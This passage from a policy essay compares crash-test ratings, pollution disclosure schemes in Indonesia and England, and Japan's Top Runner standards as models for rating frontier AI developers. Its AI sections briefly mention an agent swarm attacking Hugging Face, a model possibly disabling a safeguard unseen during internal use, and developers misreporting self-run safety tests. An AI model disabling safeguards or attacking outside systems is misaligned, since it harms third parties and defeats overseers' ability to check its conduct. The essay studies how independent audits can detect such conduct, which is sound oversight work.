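A much larger Swedish study by Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues, *Developments in car crash safety and comparisons between results from Euro NCAP*, covered about 200,000 two-car crashes. The risk of serious or fatal injury was 22 percent lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars. It was 58 percent lower in models launched from 2015 to 2018 than in those launched in the early 1980s.

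American data on frontal crashes are less encouraging. In models from 1989 or earlier, 1.66 percent of belted drivers suffered serious or fatal injuries, compared with 1.39 percent in models from 2010 to 2021, a difference that could be due to chance. One possible reason is that carmakers tuned their cars to the speed of the government's test. Hackney and Kahane (1995), in *The New Car Assessment Program*, acknowledged a long-standing concern that a structure designed for a 35 mph test might work badly in other crashes. In crashes around the test speed, the risk of severe injury roughly halved between the late 1980s and the following two decades, but it rose in crashes at 20 to 30 mph, which are far more common. Lie and Tingvall looked for the same pattern in Sweden but didn't find it, though they couldn't study very gentle crashes.

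### Did the ratings cause the improvement?

Even if a rating predicts deaths accurately, it may not have saved anyone, because carmakers might have built the same cars without it. Of the vehicles IIHS put through its side test, 17 percent were rated good in 2003, more than half by 2007, and all in 2010. But carmakers had also committed as an industry to fit head-protecting side airbags, which would make collisions with SUVs safer, and new federal side-impact rules took effect in 2010. Both contributed to the rise in scores, as did cheaper airbags and better steel.

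Carmakers had some reason to think buyers would notice the ratings. For *Consumer survey about vehicle choice*, McCartt and Wells (2010) interviewed 928 American drivers, who ranked safety second only to quality and reliability when choosing a car. More than three-quarters said they had seen safety ratings or similar information. People may exaggerate how much they care about safety when an interviewer asks, so sales are better evidence.

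When IIHS published its first small overlap results in August 2012, the Volvo S60 was one of only two models rated good. In *Survey of Volvo dealers about effects of small overlap frontal crash test*, dealers who gave sales figures reported selling 41 percent more S60s in the week after the announcement than in the week before. *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales* (Cicchino, 2013) repeated the survey with Subaru and Jeep dealers the next year. Sales of the Forester, which was rated well, rose 14 percent, while sales of the poorly rated Patriot fell slightly. But a one-week comparison can't show whether the effect lasted, or how many buyers would have bought the same car a month later.

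*Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* (Duong and Scott, 2025) uses a better method to isolate the effect. IIHS gives its Top Safety Pick award to cars that do well across its tests, and it changes the required results every year, so a car can gain or lose the award without any change in its own results. Duong and Scott use these changes and data on new-car sales in Texas from 2014 to 2019 to separate the effect of the award from the effects of the car's other qualities. Their findings fit earlier research showing that buyers respond strongly to prominent labels, even incomplete ones.

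### The untested side

The best evidence that ratings change cars comes from crash tests on the side that wasn't rated. IIHS ran its small overlap test only on the driver's side, because every car on the road has a driver but many have no passenger. At first most models did badly. By June 2016, 13 carmakers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating. To see whether passengers had benefited too, IIHS engineers took seven small SUVs with good ratings and crashed them on the passenger side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives the results.

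| Model | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4 on the passenger's side than on the driver's side, and the door came open. In the Rogue the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off. With the bumper covers removed, engineers could see that these two vehicles were built differently on each side. The Forester and CX-5 looked symmetrical, but the barrier also pushed much further into them on the passenger's side, probably because their makers had used stronger or thicker material on the driver's side.

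The remaining three vehicles were about equally strong on both sides. The Encore lost its good rating only because the dummy's head slid between two airbags, and the small differences in the Tucson and CR-V could have been normal variation between tests. So four of the seven had clearly better structures on the side IIHS tested.

General technical progress would have strengthened both sides. The law can't explain the difference between the driver's and passenger's sides either, because only IIHS ran a small overlap test. IIHS also put the CR-V and RAV4 through its older frontal test on the passenger's side, and both did well. Other countries also run that older test on the driver's side, which in some of them is the right, so carmakers had reason to strengthen both sides of a model they sold worldwide. For small overlap crashes, at least, it was the test that led carmakers to act, and some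 did little beyond what it measured.

These companies hadn't deceived anyone, unlike the carmakers who cheated on diesel emissions tests. Their drivers were safer, and IIHS had encouraged them to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly. But a buyer who saw a good rating couldn't have known that it didn't apply to the passenger.

IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017. None of the first midsize cars it tested had a poor or marginal structure on that side, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). In April 2018, the trade magazine FenderBender reported that five of seven small SUVs in a new round of tests were rated good on that side. By then a car needed at least an acceptable passenger-side rating to win the top IIHS award.

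### When almost every car gets top marks

A successful rating gradually stops helping buyers choose, because nearly every car ends up with the highest grade. In 2019 the Consumer Federation of America complained of "starflation" in NHTSA's ratings, when most vehicles had the same number of stars and the tests had barely changed in 40 years. The *Car Book* used NHTSA's own crash data to rank the cars from 1 to 10, and showed that they still differed.

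Finer grades help only if the remaining differences between cars matter for safety. Canadian Underwriter's *Full Frontal Crashes* describes an IIHS study of people seriously injured in frontal crashes despite wearing seat belts. Only 6 percent had been in crashes like NHTSA's full-width test, and none of them had died. Ranking cars more precisely on that test would have given buyers more information about a danger that carmakers had largely dealt with, while people were being hurt in other kinds of crashes.

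IIHS has therefore kept changing what it tests. It introduced the small overlap test because nearly all vehicles were doing well in the older frontal test, but people were still dying in frontal crashes. In 2021 it introduced a side test with a heavier, faster barrier that delivers 82 percent more energy. IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* reports that 20 small SUVs, all rated good in the old test, received a wide range of grades in the new one. In 2022 IIHS added a dummy in the back seat to the older frontal test. It has also retired tests that no longer distinguished between products, including its booster seat ratings.

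By then, some of the retired tests had close equivalents in federal law. Rules on head restraints came to match IIHS requirements for height and position, and from 2013 the government phased in a roof-strength standard similar to what IIHS required for a good rating. This resembles a rising minimum, since the insurers found out what carmakers could achieve and the government later required it of everyone. Carmakers had less reason to hold back than under an automatic scheme, because the government hadn't promised in advance to make the best result compulsory.

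### How much of this would work for frontier AI

Crash-test ratings work as well as they do because the tests are repeatable, the grades can be checked against real crashes, buyers have a reason to care about them, and the raters don't depend on carmakers. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions much better than others.

Even crash tests of nearly identical cars can give different results. In the early 1980s NHTSA crashed 14 Chevrolet Citations, built one after another to be as alike as possible, at three test sites. The driver's head-injury score typically varied by about a quarter of its average, although chest measurements varied by only a tenth. AI testers can reduce this problem by putting the same request to a model thousands of times at little cost. But while a crash-tested car is the same as the one in the showroom, a developer can change a model's safeguards after the test, and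 customers connect models to tools and data that the testers never saw. An AI rating would therefore need an expiry date and a precise description of the version it covers.

The lack of real AI accidents to learn from is a much bigger problem. Teoh and Lund had data on 357 driver deaths over about 53 million vehicle-years. Suppose five AI models each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and five others each have a 2 percent chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 2,300 model-years of data from each group, which would take about 460 years to collect. Roughly 70 catastrophes would happen in that time.

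Researchers could check laboratory tests for more common failures against real incidents. For example, if one model is much more vulnerable to prompt injection than another in a test, they could check whether its customers suffer more of these attacks. They would need a record of incidents nearly as complete as the national census of fatal crashes that Teoh and Lund used. But a score that predicts everyday failures might not predict catastrophic ones. Euro NCAP's early star ratings corresponded to differences between cars in severe injuries but not in minor ones, even though both happened in the same collisions.

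Buyers push carmakers toward safety more than they would push AI developers, because a crash rating mostly describes how well a car protects the people inside it. A heavier car is safer for its occupants, but Duong and Scott cite estimates that an extra 1,000 pounds raises the risk of death in the other car in a collision by up to 47 percent. Crash ratings leave out weight. Including it would make them describe the buyer's risk more accurately, but for every 100 pounds added to the average car, buyers would then choose a car about 7 pounds heavier. AI customers also pay mainly for their own protection, not that of strangers.

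A rater can partly get around this by requiring both kinds of protection for a single award. IIHS required good headlights for its top award in 2018, and it marks headlights down if they dazzle oncoming drivers. Vehicles with headlights rated good for visibility have 23 percent fewer night-time crashes with pedestrians than those with headlights rated poor. A buyer who chooses an award-winning car to protect their family therefore also protects pedestrians. An AI award could likewise require both strong safeguards against weapons misuse and the reliability that customers want. But a developer could ignore the award if customers were happy with separate results for reliability alone.

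As for independence, IIHS is funded by auto insurers, which lose money when cars crash. Insurers of AI developers would similarly want to prevent routine losses, but policies have limits, so an insurer would lose no more from a catastrophe than from any other claim that reached the limit. A government rater has no such financial interest, but it can lose political support. For example, the officials behind the first *Car Book* rushed to publish it before January 1981 in case a new president took office.

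A crash tester can also buy a car from a dealer without asking the manufacturer. Anyone can similarly pay to use a released AI model, but testing it before release, or with its safeguards switched off, requires the developer's cooperation. A regulator would need a legal right to run those tests in order to rate AI models as independently as IIHS rates cars.

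## Regulators' public ratings of polluters in Indonesia and England

Crash ratings appeal to car buyers who want to protect themselves and their families. Water pollution mostly harms people downstream, who may never buy anything from the polluter, so rating polluters is more like rating AI developers on the harm their models could do to outsiders. Government agencies in Indonesia and England have published ratings of polluters. Many of Indonesia's worst factories cut their pollution within months. England's water companies improved at first, but for 2025 they received the fewest stars since the ratings began.

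### Indonesia's five colors

In the 1980s and 1990s Indonesian industry often grew by more than 10 percent a year, and the national environmental agency, BAPEDAL, lacked the resources to control what factories released into rivers. Since 1989 the government had relied on secret, legally nonbinding agreements with polluters. In June 1995 BAPEDAL began rating factories publicly instead. Its Program for Pollution Control Evaluation and Rating (PROPER) cost about $350 per firm per year and gave each factory one of five colors. *Public Disclosure of Industrial Pollution* (García López, Sterner and Afsah 2004) describes the colors as follows:

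| Color | What the factory had done |
|---|---|
| Gold | Met international standards of excellence, including clean technology and less waste |
| Green | Polluted well below the legal limit, with good maintenance and reporting |
| Blue | Met the legal limit and reported reasonably often |
| Red | Made some effort, but broke the legal limit and reported too little |
| Black | Made almost no effort |

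BAPEDAL's staff thought raw pollution data would confuse the public. But a pass-or-fail rating would have grouped a factory that narrowly missed the limit with one that had done nothing to control its pollution.

In June 1995 BAPEDAL privately told 187 factories their color ratings and warned them that it would start publishing ratings in December. It also produced a one-page checklist of each factory's performance, which managers later said had made them aware of shortcomings. BAPEDAL chose which factories had to take part, concentrating on the largest polluters. By June 1998 the program covered 324 factories, and BAPEDAL had rated 168 of them in all four rounds.

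| | June 1995 | December 1995 | July 1997 | June 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | 4 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Blue | 55 | 67 | 81 | 70 |
| Red | 103 | 95 | 77 | 91 |
| Black | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Share meeting legal limits | 35% | 42% | 52% | 45% |

Five of the six black factories improved during the six-month warning period, as did about a quarter of the red ones. But 17 of the 55 blue factories fell below the legal standard in the same period. Some of these changes may have been due to chance, since a factory close to the limit can change color without changing how it operates. Compliance fell again in 1998 during the Asian financial crisis. The crisis also ended the program, though Indonesia later began reviving it.

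Nabiel Makarim, the official who conceived PROPER, expected bad publicity to work better than good publicity because Indonesians strongly fear losing face. The factories with the worst ratings did improve most, as he expected, but they also had the easiest improvements left to make, so shame may not be the whole explanation.

### Factories inside and outside the program

Factories might have become cleaner without PROPER, so the color ratings alone can't show that it reduced pollution. García López and colleagues therefore compared factories in the program with others outside it, using monthly readings from two years before the launch to two years after. One measure was biochemical oxygen demand (BOD), the amount of oxygen needed to break down the waste in a factory's water.

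Among factories with poor records, joining PROPER lowered biochemical oxygen demand by an estimated 16 percent after one month and 32 percent after six months. Chemical oxygen demand, a similar measure, fell by 33 percent. These estimates compare 44 factories in the program with 41 outside it. For factories that already had good records, the estimates were too unstable to support a conclusion.

The comparison group makes a large difference. At textile mills with poor records, BOD was already falling by about 1.7 percent a month, or roughly a third over two years. A researcher who looked only at mills in PROPER before and after the launch would have credited the program with that decline too.

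But BAPEDAL didn't choose the factories at random. García López and colleagues found no systematic difference between the two groups, and thought BAPEDAL had left some polluters out because its budget was small. Even so, the groups may have differed in ways that affected how quickly they cleaned up.

A factory could also have lowered its pollution concentration by adding water. The available data suggest that water flows rose by about 10 percent, partly because of higher production. A factory that cut its concentration by 32 percent while using 10 percent more water would still release about 25 percent less pollution, so dilution can't explain most of the improvement.

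PROPER's only rewards and penalties came from publicity, according to *Which Firms are More Sensitive to Public Disclosure Schemes for Pollution Control?* (2009). But factory owners may also have taken the ratings as a sign that the government was about to get tougher, and García López and colleagues couldn't separate this from other reasons to clean up. A private scorecard can embarrass a company as much as an official one, but it is less likely to make the company expect new rules. This may be one reason the lowest-ranked AI developers could ignore the Future of Life Institute's survey.

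### A randomized trial in Maharashtra

Researchers in the Indian state of Maharashtra designed a trial to test whether ratings work by informing factories or by exposing them to public pressure. According to EPIC's *Information disclosure to improve environmental regulation*, the state's rating scheme began in June 2017 and was India's first mandatory rating of factories based on government pollution tests. The dirtiest factories get one star and the cleanest get five.

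IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution* describes a trial in which researchers randomly chose which factories would have their ratings published and which would receive them privately. If the first group cut pollution more than the second, public pressure would be the likely reason. The trial had grown from 79 factories to 269 and was still running when IGC described it.

PROPER didn't allow this comparison because BAPEDAL told every factory in advance that its rating would become public. The factories that improved during the warning period may have been responding to the checklist, the threat of publicity, or both.

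### England's stars

England's Environment Agency has rated the country's nine large water and sewerage companies every year since 2011. Each company gets one to four stars. In 2024 the rating depended on seven measures:

- pollution incidents of all kinds from sewers and sewage works
- serious pollution incidents
- the share of incidents that the company reported itself
- whether treated wastewater stayed within legal limits
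- whether the company completed planned environmental improvements on time
- how it disposed of sewage sludge
- whether it had enough water to meet demand.

The Environment Agency marks each measure green, amber or red against a target, and uses the results to work out a company's stars. It reviews the targets every five years. All nine companies can get four stars, but the agency also ranks them by the stars they have accumulated. Its descriptions of the star ratings have become less comparative. The *Anglian Water EPA data report 2025* (2026) shows that three stars meant an "above average company" until 2015 and a "good company" from 2016.

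Ofwat, which regulates the industry's prices and investment, used two of the agency's measures as performance commitments for 2020 to 2025. A company could gain or lose money depending on its total number of pollution incidents and its compliance with discharge limits. Since 2025, a one-star rating or any incident in the most serious category has also blocked bonuses for a company's executives. News Anyway's *Environment Secretary promises tougher action on water bosses* (2026) reports that these rules stopped bonuses for six chief executives after the 2025 results.

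The bonus rule gives a one-star company a reason to reach two stars, but no reason to go from two to four. Incidents in the most serious category fell from 11 in 2024 to six in 2025, but the numbers are too small and the rule too new to conclude that the rule caused the drop.

### Fewer stars, but a harder test

The combined ratings of the nine companies rose until 2020 and have mostly fallen since. The table gives the results for selected years.

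| | 2011 | 2015 | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, out of 36 | 23 | 28 | 30 | 25 | 19 | 16 |
| Serious pollution incidents | 115 | 59 | 44 | 47 | 75 | 74 |
| All pollution incidents | 2,660 | 1,742 | 1,919 | 2,174 | 2,801 | 2,666 |

The figures up to 2024 come from two 2025 Environment Agency publications, *Environmental performance assessment (EPA) star ratings 2011 to 2024* and *Water and sewerage companies in England*. The 2025 star total comes from the agency's *Regulators publish first joint report on water industry performance*. The incident counts come from UA.News' *Eight water companies in England receive low environmental ratings*, which took them from the Guardian.

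The published stars understate the companies' long-term improvement because the agency kept tightening its targets. The published total rose by only two stars from 2011 to 2023, but when the agency rescored earlier years by its 2024 method, the total was 11 stars in 2011, 25 in 2023 and 19 in 2024. Cook reports in *England's water companies post worst environmental score on record* that tougher requirements and weaker results both contributed to the fall in 2025.

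The incident counts are also hard to interpret, because companies now report more of the incidents themselves. The share they reported rose from 66 percent in 2011 to 85 percent in 2024. Incidents first reported by someone else fell from about 900 to 420, while those the companies reported rose from about 1,760 to 2,380. Companies may have been finding spills that nobody would have noticed before, or reporting spills sooner.

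Serious incidents, which are harder to miss, rose by 60 percent in 2024, so at least some of that year's decline was probably real. The Environment Agency blamed wet weather, poor maintenance and years of underinvestment, but also said closer monitoring had exposed more failures. Water UK, which represents the industry, says blockages or vandalism caused more than half of the incidents in 2025.

Severn Trent has earned four stars every year since 2019, but its success hasn't started a race to the top. Five companies had four stars in 2020, but only Severn Trent did in 2024 and 2025. South West Water has never had more than two.

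Southern Water got three stars in each year from 2015 to 2017, but has had only one or two since. In 2024 it was responsible for 15 of the 75 serious incidents, missed the target for reporting its own incidents, and had the lowest share of storm overflows with reliable monitoring data. For 2025, Southern Water, South West Water, Thames Water and Yorkshire Water were the four companies with a single star, according to LBC's *'People are sick of excuses'*. Despite the bad publicity, Southern Water's serious pollution incidents rose in the six months to September 2026, while leaks and sewer flooding improved, according to the company's own summary in OnTheWight's *Southern Water interim report* (2026).

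From 2027 the Environment Agency will give water companies a number and a description instead of stars, according to its *Revamped ratings to drive better water company performance*. The agency also warns that new reporting guidance will make the number of pollution incidents appear to rise.

### Letting polluters count their own pollution

Regulators in both countries used some data from the companies they rated. In García López and colleagues' sample, factories supplied 34.5 percent of the BOD readings. After allowing for differences between factories, these readings were 13 percent lower than official ones at factories with poor records and 24 percent lower at those with good records, though the difference between 13 and 24 percent could be due to chance. The factories' readings may have been lower because they chose good days to take samples or reported false numbers, or because inspectors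 visited when they suspected a problem.

PROPER's main result holds despite this difficulty. When García López and colleagues accounted for who took each reading, the program's estimated effect changed little. BAPEDAL also took most of the readings at factories with poor records, where it found the largest improvement.

In England, a company that counts its pollution incidents carefully will look worse than one that ignores them, so the Environment Agency encourages honesty by also scoring companies on the share of incidents they report themselves. It expected them to report at least 80 percent by 2025.

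In a hypothetical example, two companies each have 100 spills, and members of the public report 20 of each company's spills. The honest company reports its other 80, so the regulator records 100 incidents, of which the company reported 80 percent. The dishonest company reports only 30 of its other 80, so the regulator records just 50 incidents. That company appears to have had fewer spills, but it misses the target because it reported only 60 percent of the recorded incidents.

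The check works only if outsiders notice some of the spills. If nobody did, the dishonest company could report 30 spills, hide 70 and get a perfect score for self-reporting. English companies reported 85 percent of all incidents in 2024 but only 63 percent of serious ones, down from 74 percent the year before. Other people may be quicker to notice serious pollution, but the figures show why a regulator shouldn't rely on companies' reports alone.

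*Reforming the water sector* (2026), by MPs on the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee, calls for sufficient verification of the data companies supply. The Environment Agency has already increased its own checks, carrying out more than 10,000 inspections of water company sites and equipment in 2025 to 2026.

### Judging each company against the others

A regulator often doesn't know how few incidents a well-run company could have. In 1985 the economist Andrei Shleifer proposed yardstick competition as a way to regulate local monopolies without this knowledge.

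Suppose three water companies have incident rates of 4, 6 and 8, and the regulator sets each company's target at the average of the other two. A company pays £1 million for every point above its target and receives £1 million for every point below it.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident rate | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Target | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Payment | receives £3 million | none | pays £3 million |
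| Rate after C improves | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| New target | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| New payment | receives £2 million | pays £1 million | pays £1 million |

Company C can't loosen its own target by performing badly, because its target depends only on the performance of A and B. It saves £1 million for every point it cuts, so it gains from any improvement that costs less than £1 million per point. C's improvement also makes the targets of A and B stricter, so B now has to pay even though its own performance hasn't changed.

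Yardstick competition also protects companies from bad luck that affects them all. If a wet year adds 3 to every rate, the three targets also rise by 3 and the payments stay the same. The Environment Agency's targets don't adjust this way, so companies could lose stars in 2024 partly because of the rain.

But the regulator can't distinguish bad luck from shared neglect. If all three companies have a rate of 8, every target is 8 and nobody pays anything. The companies would also benefit from agreeing to stay at 8, because if they all cut their rates to 4, each would pay for the work, but every target would also be 4 and nobody would earn a reward. As with the auction's relative reward, the scheme depends on each company being tempted to break such an agreement. One company could earn £1 million by cutting its rate to 7 while the others stayed at 8.

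England's fixed targets don't have this weakness. In 2024 no company met the target for sewage pollution incidents, for the second year in a row, and seven of the nine missed it by a wide margin. Under the yardstick in the example, the companies with fewer incidents than the others would still have received money.

Yardsticks also work only if the companies are reasonably alike. If C had much older sewers than A and B, it might pay every year for a problem its current managers didn't create. The Environment Agency allows for company size by counting sewage incidents per 10,000 km of sewer, but that doesn't adjust for the pipes' age.

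### Why the results differed

England's early results were closer to Indonesia's than its latest ratings suggest. From 2011 to 2015, pollution incidents in England fell by 35 percent. No one can tell how much of this drop the star ratings caused, because the agency rated all nine companies from the beginning and left no comparison group. Indonesia also lost some of its early gains. Among the 168 factories rated in every round, 29 more met the legal limits in July 1997 than at the start, but a year later only 17 more did. The countries' results may differ partly because England's ratings have lasted long enough for early progress to reverse.

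Starting compliance probably explains more. Nearly two-thirds of the Indonesian factories were breaking the law in June 1995, and some could cut pollution substantially by changing how they operated, without buying new equipment. In England, 98.8 percent of treatment works met the numerical limits in their permits in 2024. Much of the remaining pollution came from sewers and pumping stations, which are expensive to replace. The regulators have allowed companies in England to spend £98 billion from 2025 to 2030, though this also covers other parts of the service.

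Some companies have failed to finish work that customers had already funded, so cost isn't the only obstacle. In England and Wales, companies missed the deadline for 142 of 2,254 environmental improvements planned for 2025.

The companies also face different commercial pressures. English households can't switch water companies if theirs is rated badly, but many of the Indonesian factories made textiles, paper, rubber or plywood, and their customers could buy elsewhere. Investors may also respond to ratings. García López and colleagues cite a study of 130 American firms in which those whose share prices fell most after bad publicity about their toxic releases later cut those releases the most.

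England imposed far more penalties than Indonesia, so penalties don't explain the difference. The Environment Agency has completed 73 prosecutions of water companies since 2015, with fines totalling more than £172 million. But that averages less than £2 million per company per year, while the industry as a whole plans to spend nearly £20 billion a year. Companies may find it cheaper to pay small fines than to prevent pollution. Rather than ever larger fines, the parliamentary committee wants quicker intervention at failing companies and a real threat of special administration, a form of insolvency for essential services.

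### Developers that supply their own safety evidence

Frontier AI developers resemble Indonesia's factories in that most of their customers can switch, and some developers haven't taken inexpensive steps such as publishing a safety framework. A compulsory government rating might persuade them to do so fairly quickly. Protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is more like replacing England's sewers, in that bad publicity wouldn't make the work affordable. Anthropic has said that a company may not be able to do it alone.

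A regulator could also copy PROPER's private warning by telling a developer that its safeguards had failed a test and giving it time to fix them before publishing the result. Six months was reasonable for a factory, but by then an AI developer might have replaced the model. The repair period would have to be shorter, or the warning would have to come before release.

Reliance on self-reported data would be a bigger problem for AI. Developers run many of the tests that their safety claims depend on, and even a small bias could change a close ranking. Suppose one developer's model fails 10 percent of the time and a rival's fails 12 percent. If the rival's reported figure is 24 percent too low, as BOD readings from Indonesian factories with good records were, the rival will report about 9 percent and rank first.

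A regulator could detect misreporting by repeating a random sample of every developer's tests and publishing any difference. It should include developers with good reputations, since good records didn't stop Indonesian factories from reporting lower pollution readings than inspectors found.

Incidents inside an AI company would be harder to check. Hugging Face could notice when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked it, but there may be no outside witness if a model disables a safeguard during internal use. In the invented example of the two water companies, the dishonest one got a perfect self-reporting score once outsiders stopped noticing spills. An AI developer could get a perfect score the same way unless someone independent, such as an embedded evaluator or California's outside verifiers, could inspect its records.

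Auditors also need some protection from the companies they audit. In 2015 the Indian state of Gujarat issued rules that stop environmental auditors from negotiating their fees with the factories they inspect. According to IGC, the system assigns auditors at random, pays them from a central pool or at fixed rates, and has independent technical staff recheck some of their work. A regulator could apply the same rules to AI testers, but it would need several qualified firms, each with enough access to repeat the developer's tests.

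## Japan's Top Runner standards and the US Performance Track

Japan's Top Runner program, which began in 1999, uses the most energy-efficient refrigerator, car or television on the market to set a standard that every manufacturer must later meet. Yardstick competition, by contrast, sets each company's target from the average of its rivals. From 2000 to 2009, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran Performance Track, a program that gave environmental leaders public recognition and lighter oversight but left the rules for everyone else unchanged.

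### Turning the best product into a standard

Japan has had energy efficiency standards since 1979, at first only for refrigerators, air conditioners and cars. Officials set them using information from manufacturers. *Top Runner Program* (2015), a government booklet, concedes that this gave manufacturers a lot of discretion and may have produced smaller savings than expected. In 1998 Japan changed the law to base each target on the most efficient product. The new program started with 11 types of product and covered 31 by 2015.

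Setting a standard usually takes about a year and a half. Officials work with the industry to measure every product on sale, find the most efficient one, and consider whether manufacturers could do better by the deadline. For example, the 2010 standard for small air conditioners was 3 to 4 percent stricter than the best products of 2005, according to the International Energy Agency's page *Japan-Top runner-Room AC,Split AC*.

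A 21-inch television can't use as little electricity as a 15-inch one, so the target for televisions allows larger screens to use more. Officials also ignore some unusual products when they set targets, such as those made to order and those that a company probably sells at a loss to improve its image. Otherwise one manufacturer could set the target for the whole industry with a showpiece that nobody could afford to mass-produce.

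A manufacturer has to meet the target on average, weighted by the number of units it ships in Japan. Suppose the target for a type of refrigerator is 300 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year. A company that sells 600 refrigerators using 250 kWh and 400 using 375 kWh averages 300, so it complies. Averaging lets a company keep selling a less efficient model that customers like, as long as it sells enough efficient ones.

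Manufacturers have between three and ten years to reach a target. If a large manufacturer falls far short, the minister can recommend improvements, then publish the recommendation, then order the company to comply. A fine comes only after these steps, and missing the target for one category doesn't automatically lead to even a recommendation. According to the policy profile *Japan's Top Runner Programme*, the government had never taken enforcement action, because manufacturers had consistently met or exceeded their targets.

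### How much efficiency improved

The Energy Conservation Center, Japan (ECCJ) published the first results in *Top Runner Program Outcomes* (2006), and the 2015 booklet adds those of the next round. The table's last column converts the achieved improvement into the electricity saved in doing the same job.

| Product and target year | Expected improvement | Achieved improvement | Electricity saved |
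|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerators, 2004 | 30.5% | 55.2% | 55% |
| Small air conditioners, 2004 | 66.1% | 67.8% | 40% |
| Refrigerators, 2010 | 21.0% | 43.0% | 43% |
| Small air conditioners, 2010 | 22.4% | 16.3% | 14% |

Japan measures improvement differently for refrigerators and air conditioners, so the percentages can't be compared directly. The refrigerator figure is the fall in electricity use, from 647 to 290 kWh a year in the first round, while the air conditioner figure is the rise in cooling or heating per unit of electricity. The 67.8 percent improvement in air conditioners therefore cut electricity use by a smaller proportion than the 55.2 percent improvement in refrigerators.

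The booklet claims that every product category did better than expected, but air conditioners fell short in the second round. The shortfall doesn't prove that any company broke the rules, since average efficiency also depends on which models people buy.

The refrigerator figures have a different problem. The average new refrigerator used 290 kWh a year in the official test in 2004 and 572 kWh in 2005, because Japan had switched to a test with more realistic temperatures and settings. The old test had understated how much electricity all refrigerators used. Older refrigerators would presumably have used more in the new test too, so the 55 percent saving may be roughly right, but the published averages can't confirm it.

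The figures also don't show what manufacturers would have done without the program. bigEE, an information service on energy efficiency, credits Top Runner and its labels with a 9.5 percent increase in appliance makers' spending on research and development. That increase would suggest real effort, but it doesn't measure how much electricity the program saved.

The minimum also rises only when the regulator resets it. *Japan to revise energy-saving targets for air conditioners* (The Nation Thailand, October 2021) reported that the ministry was about to revise its targets for household air conditioners for the first time in 15 years.

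### Why a leader might hold back

A manufacturer that releases an unusually efficient product before officials measure the market makes its own future target stricter, so it may do better to delay the release. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

A hypothetical manufacturer has an improvement that would bring in an extra $10 million a year. Officials will measure the market in a year, and if the improvement sets the new target, meeting it across the whole product range will later cost the manufacturer $15 million. If no rival can match the improvement, the manufacturer saves $5 million by keeping it in the laboratory until after the measurement.

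Competition can make releasing the more efficient product the better choice. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that a rival will release something equally efficient before officials measure the market. Holding back then has an expected cost of $6 million, because the manufacturer may face the strict target anyway, without having earned anything from its improvement. Releasing the product costs less, a net $5 million. If officials won't measure the market for two years, the manufacturer earns $20 million first and gains by releasing the product even if it has no rivals.

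A leader might even want a strict standard if its rivals would find it much more expensive to meet. Amano and Ohashi (2018), in *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change*, investigated which incentive was stronger among Japanese television makers. They had sales data on 854 models from April 2008 to March 2012 and focused on six manufacturers that sold 97 percent of the televisions. Officials set the 2012 standards around February 2009.

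Right after February 2009, the efficiency of the best new full-HD televisions jumped, as if manufacturers had been waiting. Lower-resolution sets showed no such jump. The jump could have had other causes, so Amano and Ohashi estimated what buyers wanted and what televisions cost to make, then simulated how a stricter standard would affect profits. The table shows how a 10 percent stricter standard would change the annual profits of the makers of the most efficient sets.

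| Who has to meet the stricter standard | Full-HD sets | Lower-resolution sets |
|---|---|---|
| Every manufacturer | −$6.42 million | −$19.06 million |
| Only the leader | −$6.37 million | −$18.84 million |
| Only its rivals | −$0.02 million | −$0.20 million |

In the last row, the leader lost a little money even though it was exempt and all its rivals had to comply. The rivals brought out efficient televisions at fairly low prices and took some of the leader's customers. The manufacturers' costs were too similar for a strict standard to hurt rivals more than the leader, so no company had a reason to push the standard up.

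Amano and Ohashi conclude that the prospect of stricter standards led manufacturers to hold back their full-HD sets, but not their lower-resolution ones. In the lower-resolution market, a few leaders made more by selling efficient televisions immediately than they stood to lose later. These results depend on a simplified model in which each manufacturer expects the best product now on sale to set the target and doesn't consider how its rivals would react to a stricter one.

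If manufacturers do hold back efficiency improvements until the target is set, comparing products before and after a standard exaggerates its benefits, because efficiency starts artificially low and then jumps. Some of the large gains in the earlier table could have arisen this way.

Michaelis and Ziesemer (2015) reach a more pessimistic result with a theoretical model of two companies and two periods. Both companies offer less efficient products before the standard and more efficient ones afterwards, and total energy use over the two periods stays the same. Consumers still benefit, because the standard makes the products more alike and price competition stronger. This benefit would matter little if the standard were meant to protect people who buy nothing from either company.

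Companies can also hold back by claiming that an improvement is impossible. In the 1970s American carmakers said they couldn't meet new emissions limits, and the EPA extended the deadline. Two months later, according to Amano and Ohashi, a major manufacturer announced that it could use technology that met the limits.

Some governments have encouraged leaders to come forward by offering a "golden carrot", a large reward for whoever introduces the most efficient product. Like the auction premium, this reward offsets part of what a leader loses by raising the standard, but the public pays for it.

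### A rising minimum for AI safety

In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a federal law with a rising minimum for frontier developers. Under ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, each developer would publish a safety framework covering five dangers:

- chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons
- cyberattacks
- AI that automates AI research
- large-scale manipulation
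- loss of control over AI systems.

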